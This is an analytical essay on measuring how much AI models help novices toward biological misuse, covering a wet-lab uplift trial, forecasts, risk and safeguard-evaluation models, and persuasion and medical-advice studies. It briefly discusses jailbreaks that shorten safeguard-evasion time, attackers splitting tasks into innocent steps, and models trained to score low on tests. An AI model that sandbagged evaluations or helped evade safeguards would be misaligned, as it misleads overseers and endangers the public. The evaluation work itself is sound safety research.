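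With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. Five people in the internet group completed the core sequence, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. If the internet group's true success rate is 6.6%, the AI group's would have to be about 21%, or 3.2 times as high, for the trial to have an 80% chance of reaching significance with Fisher's test.

Hong and colleagues calculate slightly more favourable figures, with 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. On those figures, a true completion rate of about 19% in the AI group would give 80% power. On either set of figures, AI would have had to roughly triple the completion rate for the trial to reach that power. If AI had doubled the rate, the trial would more likely than not have missed the effect.

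So the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models made no difference. The interval around the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it to about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. In absolute terms, the AI group's true rate could be anywhere from 9.9 percentage points below the internet group's to 6.9 points above it.

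To show that AI has no important effect, researchers have to say in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below that size. This trial would be reassuring about mid-2025 models if only a fivefold or larger increase mattered, but not if a 1.5-fold increase did. Nobody had agreed on a figure beforehand, so readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same interval.

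Much larger trials could reduce this uncertainty. For an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group. For the same chance of ruling out a 1.5-fold increase when AI has no effect, they would need about 1,350. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an AI research organisation that helped set it up. That is about $12,400 per participant. At that average, a trial with 250 people per group would cost about $6 million, and one with 1,350 per group would cost more than $33 million.

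Using easier tasks would reduce the number of participants needed. If half of unaided novices succeeded, about 95 people in each group would be enough to rule out a 1.5-fold increase. Cell culture came close to that rate, which is why the trial measured AI's effect on it fairly precisely. But growing cells is much further from making a virus than completing the core sequence is, so researchers would have a more precise result but be less sure what it implied about making a virus.

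### What went wrong in molecular cloning

In its account of the trial, METR asked how anyone could search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice from the models. A team from SecureBio and RAND did some of this for the cloning task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November, reports the results.

In this task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a set of 17, choose a suitable method for joining them, and then join them in the laboratory. The choices depend on reading the sequences and require no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help.

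The original analysis suggested that choosing the right materials was easy. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the trial's researchers judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so 44 people appeared to have known what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, with the right ones among them. A participant who ordered half the set would have counted as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked participants' notebooks to see which fragments each of them had used in their last attempt:

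| AI group, molecular cloning | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the wrong fragments | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right fragments but the wrong method | Not counted | 4 |
| Had a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a plan that could work | 21% | 41% |

The number of successes is the same in both columns, but the explanation for the failures changes. In the original coding, 44 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed seemed to lack manual skill. After the recoding, 31 of the 48 had a plan that could not have worked at any level of skill, and only 17 had a workable one.

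The 41% figure is the most optimistic estimate of hands-on skill. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able at the bench, in which case the others would have done worse even with the right plan. If none of the other 31 could have done the lab work, the success rate among everyone who requested materials would have stayed at 12 in 60, or 20%, however good their advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how those 31 would have done. The 41% figure is also imprecise, because 12 successes out of 29 gives a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%.

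Even so, better advice on one decision that involves no laboratory work could have changed the trial's result for this task. If 41% of all 60 people had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. Its success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group, and the difference would have been statistically significant.

A wrong choice of fragments does not prove that a model recommended it. The participant may have asked a vague question, left out the sequences or ignored a correct answer. The conversations do show that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author at Active Site, describes the same problem in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial's own data fit this too. People with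 AI submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than people without it, but they were no quicker to submit a correct one. (This comparison used the original definition of a correct request, which the recoding showed to be too generous.)

The recoded figures cover only the AI group, so they show where its members failed but not whether they would have chosen better without AI. To find that out, researchers need the same count for the internet group, whose members faced the same 17 fragments and finished the task slightly more often.

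### Comparing the models of 2025 and 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They found that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle poorly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that uplift could be greater in a trial with newer models.

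This conclusion is tentative because the comparison measures the quality of advice, which is only one step towards success in the laboratory. The improvement also concerns mistakes that researchers already knew the older models had made. A newer model can avoid all of those and still make different ones in later parts of the task, which nobody examined because few participants reached them.

There is also a limit to what better choices of fragments and method alone could achieve in this task. They would not have helped the 17 people in the AI group who never requested materials, or another 17 who had a workable plan but failed. To help these people, a model would have to get more of them started or help them find out what was going wrong at the bench.

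### Is manual skill the barrier?

The trial revived an argument about tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. If novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, better models will add little, because a written answer can't supply it. If instead the models of 2025 were not good enough, the trial's result may already be out of date.

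Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, she says, but biologists learn to carry them out through something like an apprenticeship. A protocol may include an instruction to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample and the equipment. A novice who damages the sample may never find out why. Contamination can ruin weeks of work before anyone notices it.

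Olvera's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack. It had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists. When it sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop, it harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several stages. Olvera takes this as evidence that even specialists fail without experience of the particular steps. But some of the mistakes came from gaps in knowledge, and a good adviser might have caught them from a description. The example therefore shows that the work is difficult, but not how much of the difficulty written advice could remove.

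SecureBio takes the opposite view. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a protocol reliably or recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills.

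They cite the roughly 131,500 American degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems, as evidence that ordinary people can learn basic skills. These figures do show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, and Olvera argues that teachers matter. The figures therefore don't show whether people can learn laboratory work alone.

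The trial is better evidence on this point because its participants had no teacher. Half the internet group had passed the pipetting task by about the third day, and more than half eventually succeeded at cell culture, which Active Site had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. These results support Jia and colleagues' claim about basic skills. YouTube's popularity also fits the claim, since it suggests that novices needed to see the work done but could see it in a free video.

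The results on the harder tasks support the sceptics. More than 80% of participants failed at cloning, more than 80% at virus production, and about 94% did not complete the core sequence. Hindustan Times notes that a textbook alone can't teach the essential skill of working out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it next time. Jia and colleagues would agree that this is hard when the failure is new. They disagree with sceptics about how often an attacker would need to do it, and a trial with harmless tasks can't settle that.

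The reanalysis of the cloning task weakens the argument that manual skill was the only barrier, since at least 31 failures had another sufficient cause. Manual skill could still be important, because most people with a workable plan failed even on the optimistic estimate. The reanalysis also covers only one of the five tasks, the one that depends most on reading sequences. The mix of causes could be quite different in virus production, where participants had to keep cells healthy and get DNA into them.

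A third group that could send text and pictures to an experienced biologist instead of an AI model would have helped to separate the explanations. If that group had done no better than the internet group, this would have suggested that written advice doesn't help people at this level of skill, even when it comes from an expert. If it had done much better, the weakness would have been in the models or in how people used them. A cheaper version would give some participants the correct cloning plan at the start and compare how many succeed at the bench with and without it.

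### Other laboratory trials

The Active Site trial had few predecessors. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, researchers randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups. One group had internet access, and the other also had OpenAI's o1 model. Both groups had three days to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to produce a small marker molecule. The researchers used a laboratory instrument to check for the molecule.

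A study of this size can't measure uplift with any precision. With five people in each group, even five successes against two would not be statistically significant. The pilot was more useful for the lessons the researchers drew about designing larger studies, after recording how participants dealt with the equipment, the model and one another. The pilot's short task also had an advantage over the Active Site trial, since every participant went through the steps in order instead of choosing which of several tasks to attempt.

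No one appears to have published a trial of novices in a wet lab using models from 2026. METR does not think cost is the main obstacle. It estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to develop and that the written biology test LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, more than the whole Active Site trial. Time is a bigger obstacle. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5, which replaced some of the models in the study, while participants were still doing the lab work. METR thinks later trials could be quicker because researchers have learned how to run them, but researchers would still need a way to teach novices to use each new generation of models.

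## From laboratory success to outbreak risk: forecasts and cheaper stand-ins

Two gaps separate the Active Site trial from a decision about a current model. The trial measured whether novices could grow cells and join DNA in a supervised laboratory, not whether anyone comes to harm, and it used models from mid-2025 that developers have since replaced. Researchers have tried to bridge the first gap with forecasts and risk models. For the second, they hope to find cheap tests whose scores track the results of laboratory trials.

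### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the trial's results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks:

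| | Internet group | AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came closest on both figures, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the groups were small, and none of the four between-group differences the institute tested was statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order a little over three-quarters of the time.

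The superforecasters' advantage came mostly from better predicting how hard novices would find the work. The gap between a group's two medians roughly measures how much the group expected AI to help, and by that measure the superforecasters and the virologists were wrong by similar amounts.

The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell only slightly, to 0.2%. A footnote implies that the first median was already 0.2% when all 77 forecasters are counted, although the main text gives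 0.3%. The second answers were also much closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates by then, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

Forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. This fivefold uplift raised the median forecast of outbreak risk to 0.7%, a little more than double the original figure. If half the participants succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

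It makes sense that the risk rose less than fivefold, because the question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists as well as attacks by novices. If novices account for a third of the original 0.3%, multiplying their 0.1% by five and leaving the other 0.2% unchanged gives 0.7%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently.

These numbers reflect people's beliefs about how a surrogate, success in the laboratory, affects the risk of an outcome, a large outbreak. The trial checked only the forecasts of laboratory success. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a lower outbreak risk, 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after, but people who are good at predicting how novices handle cells may not be good at predicting attacks. Waiting will not show which outbreak forecast is right either, because even if the yearly risk stayed constant, about 170 years without such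 an outbreak would only halve the odds that it was 0.7% rather than 0.3%.

Comparing two surveys is one way to check whether the mapping is at least consistent. In the earlier one, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to take until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The forecasters in the later survey gave their first estimates after that, and their median was again 0.3%.

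The comparison is imperfect because the panels and their definitions of an outbreak differed. Still, if forecasters had kept the earlier mapping from test results to outbreak risk, the later baseline should have been much higher. Once a model passed the test, they may have decided that passing meant less than they had thought.

In the earlier survey, experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, slightly below their figure for a high score on a written test. Making the virus is a much bigger step towards an epidemic than answering questions about it, so the conditional forecasts can't all be taken at face value.

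### Why relative uplift gives no absolute risk

A risk estimate can make the reasoning behind such forecasts explicit by splitting the expected harm per year into three factors:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × consequences

If AI changes only the chance of success, from p₀ to p₁, the extra harm is a × D × (p₁ − p₀), where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the harm from each success. Writing U for the uplift ratio p₁/p₀ turns this into a × D × p₀ × (U − 1). A study that reports only U therefore leaves the other three quantities open. Here are four invented cases in which every successful attack kills 10,000 people:

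| Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Extra deaths expected a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 5-fold | 40 |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 5-fold | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 5-fold | 40 |
| 10 | 10% | 12% | 1.2-fold | 2,000 |

The same fivefold uplift adds 40 deaths in one case and 4,000 in another, and a 1.2-fold uplift can add far more deaths than a fivefold one.

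A laboratory trial is more informative than a ratio alone because it measures success rates with and without AI. But it covers only the laboratory part of an attack, and it doesn't measure how many people would attempt one or how many would die. Analysts have to estimate those numbers from history and judgement.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through a detailed version for attacks by one to five people acting on their own. Righetti, who later co-wrote the paper on the Active Site trial, considers a future trial that finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In the same scenario, AI also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. These are some of the estimates, before and after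 AI reaches that level:

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti then excludes people whom the authorities would stop, gives each remaining attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, and assumes 2.5 million deaths if it does. In this calculation, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people who could engineer a virus grows elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. One reason is that AI only doubles the success rate of the biologists, who are the most likely to try.

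The 90% ranges are wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar central estimates, 0.1% without the new AI and 0.6% with it, though Righetti's numbers may have influenced theirs. The rates at which people would try are especially hard to check because they are far below one in a million and there are almost no cases to count.

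The Active Site trial is evidence against the ten-point gain in this scenario, at least for the models of mid-2025 on the trial's own tasks. Its 95% interval for the difference between the groups had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring, but in Righetti's model, a gain of 6.9 points with everything else unchanged would still produce most of the increase in risk that a ten-point gain does.

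Uplift ratios also depend heavily on the baseline. A gain of ten percentage points is an elevenfold uplift from the 1% that Righetti assumes for STEM graduates, but only a 2.5-fold uplift from the 6.6% that the trial measured in its internet group.

### A risk model for safeguards

Righetti's estimates leave out any further safeguards that developers might add. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with Redwood Research and others on a way to include them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testers can measure how hard it is to get around a model's safeguards, but a developer needs to know whether that is hard enough.

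*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the protected model to answer them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long that takes, then adds time for the account bans a real attacker would face. This gives E(r), the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

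The method then treats safeguards as a delay. If an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, and the attacker ends up with the same chance of success:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The yearly risk is the same product as before, averaged over how long different attackers are willing to keep going:

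R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers invest. The uplift is R with the protected model minus R with no AI. (The paper prints the success curve for the unprotected model in the formula for the risk with no AI, apparently by mistake.)

For example, suppose ten people a year each spend 100 days on an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Without AI, each has a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected model that answers two requests a day, that chance rises to 4% after 50 days and 10% after 100. If evading the safeguards adds 50 days to the first 100 requests, an attacker using the protected model needs all 100 days to make the progress that would otherwise take 50, so their chance of success is 4%.

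Expected deaths are then 1,000 a year without AI, 10,000 with the unprotected model and 4,000 with the protected one. The safeguards cut the uplift from 9,000 deaths to 3,000. If someone published a jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) that cut the evasion time to zero, the uplift would return to 9,000.

Most of the inputs are judgements:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Expert judgement |
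| Damage from a success | Expert judgement |
| Time attackers invest | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Requests made per day | Expert judgement, using capability tests |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team tests |

Even the last row involves some judgement, because testers can't try illegal ways of replacing a banned account, and someone has to extrapolate from their results to attackers who keep trying for longer than the testers did.

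In the example, if experts expected one attempt a year instead of ten, the uplift with safeguards would be 300 deaths instead of 3,000. With the same red-team results, a developer with a limit of 500 deaths would release the model under the first estimate and hold it back under the second. The safeguards would remove two-thirds of the uplift either way, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out of that fraction. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for showing that the risk is below a fixed limit, although Clymer and colleagues want to use it for the second purpose.

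A laboratory trial with unprotected models could replace some of this judgement. For the laboratory part of the attack, it measures the chance of success after a fixed time with and without AI, which gives one point on each of two curves. This measurement seems worth having, since the forecasters' median guess for the AI group was five times the true figure.

Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model and say that some of its six assumptions are false. They assume, for instance, that the number of attempts stays fixed, whereas Righetti expects AI to double the share of capable STEM graduates who would try. They also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, so the model leaves out help that would make a successful attack deadlier.

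Clymer and colleagues propose erring on the side of caution, but overestimates compound when they are multiplied together. If experts set the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage each three times too high, the estimate of risk is 27 times too high. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who does this may raise false alarms.

The method can also help a developer plan its response to a jailbreak. In one simulation, safeguards suddenly stop working, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still need time to do the work. A developer that can fix its safeguards or restrict access within a month would act in time. But the three-month figure depends on the invented inputs, and the argument fails for any harm that an attacker could cause within days.

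### Correlates of uplift

Applying any of this to a new model requires knowing how much the model raises the chance of success. SecureBio's proposed "correlates of uplift" are meant to estimate that cheaply.

SecureBio suggests starting from the records of what participants asked and what the models answered. If one model led people into a common mistake and another helped them avoid it, researchers can look for the same difference in the two models' scores on questions about that procedure. If no existing test shows it, they can write one. The reanalysis of the cloning task is a first step, because Rodriguez and colleagues identified particular errors that newer models no longer make. It can't show how many more people would have succeeded without those errors.

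To learn that, researchers need several models with both test scores and measured uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting an equation in which each test score has its own weight:

U = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

Developers could then put a new model's scores into the equation and reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. As printed, the equation gives an uplift ratio of zero for a model that scores zero on everything, which would mean that its users always fail. A useless model should have a ratio of about one, so the equation also needs a constant term.

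Each model tested on its own group of people supplies one point for fitting the equation. If the true correlation between a single test's scores and uplift were 0.8, researchers would need about ten models for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is above zero. If they observed a correlation of 0.8 across those ten models, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.34 to 0.95. If the true correlation were 0.5, they would need about 29 models. Using several tests would require more models, because each test adds a weight to estimate.

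Those figures assume that researchers measure every model's uplift perfectly. In practice, detecting even a doubling of the trial's 6.6% success rate takes about 250 people per group. Testing ten models against one shared internet group would take 2,750 participants and cost about $34 million at the Active Site trial's average cost per person. A trial that large would probably cost less per person, because many costs are fixed.

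A trial like Active Site's, in which participants could switch among several models, gives only one point on the relation between test scores and uplift, however many people take part. Giving each model its own group would produce several points. But if those models all came out within a few months of one another and scored between 40% and 50% on a test, the results would show little about a model that scores 60%. Researchers need to include weaker and stronger models, then run a later trial to see whether the equation predicts the uplift from models not used to fit it.

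Developers' published results don't fill the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine studies of uplift on harmful tasks, and only one released its data. The closest to a series is a virus-reconstruction task on which Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Uplift rises with newer models, but these are three results from one company, with no sample sizes given and no laboratory work. On another task, writing plans to acquire a bioweapon, two Anthropic reports give ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 for what appears to be the same model, Sonnet 3.7. Differences of that size between studies could easily hide a real relation or create a false one.

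Testing novices at a computer would also be cheaper than a laboratory trial, but the results may not carry over. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift on written tasks. The Active Site laboratory trial used models of roughly the same generation and found no clear uplift, though it could have missed a moderate one. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay suggests a middle option in which people write a full protocol with or without a model's help, and a trusted scientist tries it in a laboratory.

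The same reader points out that if one model clearly helps novices, a more capable successor presumably does too, and the question becomes whether its safeguards work. But a finding of no uplift applies only to the models in the trial. Correlates would therefore be most useful for deciding when newer models have made such a finding out of date.

Stand-in tests could also stop working because people rely on them. If developers trained their models to do badly on a test because high scores trigger costly safeguards, the relation researchers had previously measured between scores and uplift would predict too little uplift.

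### Trials twice a year

METR's account of the trial, written by someone who helped run it, proposes that developers keep using quick tests for every release while a separate team runs a laboratory trial about every six months to check whether those tests still mean what people think. Laboratory trials are too slow to run for every release. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and developers launched four new leading models while the Active Site trial was running.

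Two trials a year at the Active Site price of $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million. METR's author considers one trial comparable in cost to a leading written test, especially since models now outscore experts on most such tests within months. AI companies could pool money for the trials, or government institutes could run them. The author thinks the harder problem is finding people who can organise such work well.

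At the original size, however, each trial would again miss effects much smaller than a tripling of the success rate. Two trials a year with 250 people per group would come to about $12 million at the same average cost. If each trial had one AI group using a mixture of models, the two would add only two data points a year to the relation between test scores and uplift, so collecting ten would take five years. Letting participants use another model would be easy but would not add a data point. A separate group for each model would take longer to recruit but would be much more informative.

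The schedule also depends on developers being able to undo a release. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers helps novices more than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards, though it will have run a higher risk for a few months. It can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. METR's proposal doesn't apply to such releases, or to cases where the possible harm between trials would be intolerable. It also calls for companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to develop.

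After learning the 2025 results, forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Half of their forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that most forecasters had been far off about the first result. Parry and colleagues point out that AI progress on written tests has outpaced most forecasters' expectations. A repeat would show whether laboratory uplift also exceeds their forecasts.

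### When a harmless task can represent a harmful one

Regular trials and cheap tests both use harmless tasks, so someone has to show that uplift on those tasks correlates with uplift on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift on many pairs of tasks, each with a harmless proxy and the target it represents, and requiring a correlation of at least 0.25 between the two uplifts.

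A correlation of 0.25 is a low bar, but showing that a true correlation of that size is above zero takes about 120 pairs. Each pair needs two uplift measurements, so this would require about 240 experiments. The field has published only a handful of uplift experiments on harmful tasks, and most were too small to measure uplift well.

Judging how similar a proxy is to its target is also difficult because the two can make similar demands but carry different risks. In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is planning how to acquire materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The invented ratings for knowledge, reasoning and resources differ by at most 0.2 on a scale from zero to one. The risk ratings differ much more. Potential scale is 0.2 for the proxy and 0.8 for the target, and detectability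 is 0.9 for the proxy and 0.3 for the target. A harmless proxy will nearly always differ from its target in this way. If potential scale and detectability affect how much AI helps, for instance because an attacker has to buy supplies without attracting attention, the proxy will be least informative about the part of the task that makes it dangerous.

Pairs of harmless tasks could still help researchers find proxies that don't work. They might check whether uplift on an easy laboratory procedure predicts uplift on a difficult one. If it doesn't, they have little reason to expect it to predict uplift in building a weapon. Even if it does, they won't have tested whether the prediction holds for dangerous tasks.

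A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, objects that the framework treats tasks as separate units. Someone planning an attack could divide it into innocent-looking steps and work with a model on planning and troubleshooting for weeks. Even if short proxy tasks matched each step perfectly, they would miss help that builds up over many steps. The reviewer therefore wants studies in which participants work with a model over days or weeks, as a determined attacker would.

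## Persuasion, medical advice and cyberattacks: tests checked against real outcomes

Researchers who study biological misuse can compare one proxy for an attack with another, but not with a real attack. Persuasion, medical advice and cybercrime are easier to study. Researchers can count the money people give away after talking to an AI model, check what members of the public decide to do about a set of symptoms, and study the attacks that criminals make on computer networks every day.

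### Changing minds and raising money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments for AISI and the University of Oxford with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

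The human persuaders had every encouragement. Some were the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In each of these groups, the best persuader could win £1,000. The AI models still did better than every group:

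| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. This improved their results by only about one point, which could be chance. Slowing the AI down narrowed the gap much more. When it had to match the debaters' pace, writing about 50 words at a time and waiting about 90 seconds before each reply, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it writes, since the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views. Accurate and inaccurate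 claims were about equally persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6p and one with the AI raised it by 21.3p. The difference of 14.7p has a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

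The attitude experiments therefore correctly predicted that AI would do better than the canvassers in the donation experiment. They predicted the size of the difference less well, since AI had shifted attitudes a little less than twice as far as the canvassers did. But this is a single comparison, and the donation experiment used a different topic and gave the AI a different instruction. The main analyses also don't test whether the people whose attitudes changed most donated most.

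A companion study by much of the same team did measure both attitudes and actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk with AI models about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign the petitions on a separate website with their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

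The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. As with the heart-rhythm drugs, the surrogate is useful only if its effects are associated with effects on the real outcome across treatments. The correlation between a treatment's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was only 0.05 across the 15 combinations and 0.18 across the eight strategies. With so few points, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79), so a moderate correlation is still possible.

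All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 points, yet some had no detectable effect on attitudes, which worries me more than the correlations. An evaluator who used attitude change to rule out risk would have cleared a strategy that was very good at getting people to act. The likely reason is that conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but produced signatures mostly among people who already had. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for collecting signatures.

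The volume of claims may explain why AI changed more minds than the debaters did, but it doesn't necessarily explain why AI raised more money than the canvassers. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, a strategy that had worked well in the petition experiments.

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser (95% interval −2.2p to 5.0p). The donations show no clear sign of the small but lasting advantage for AI that the attitude results alone would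 have suggested.

Even a donation is partly a proxy. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a real choice, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion could affect larger or repeated gifts, or votes, differently. Their participants were also paid to have the conversation, which few targets of a political campaign would be.

### Medical advice with and without the patient

The persuasion experiments tested AI models on the people the models were meant to influence, but most medical tests of AI don't involve patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) included human participants and used ten scenarios written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

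The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 British adults. It randomly assigned 340 to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Llama 3, 314 to use Command R+, and 301 to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They had to say which conditions they suspected and what they would do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

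The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Using a model therefore made people worse at naming a relevant condition, even though the model itself could nearly always name one.

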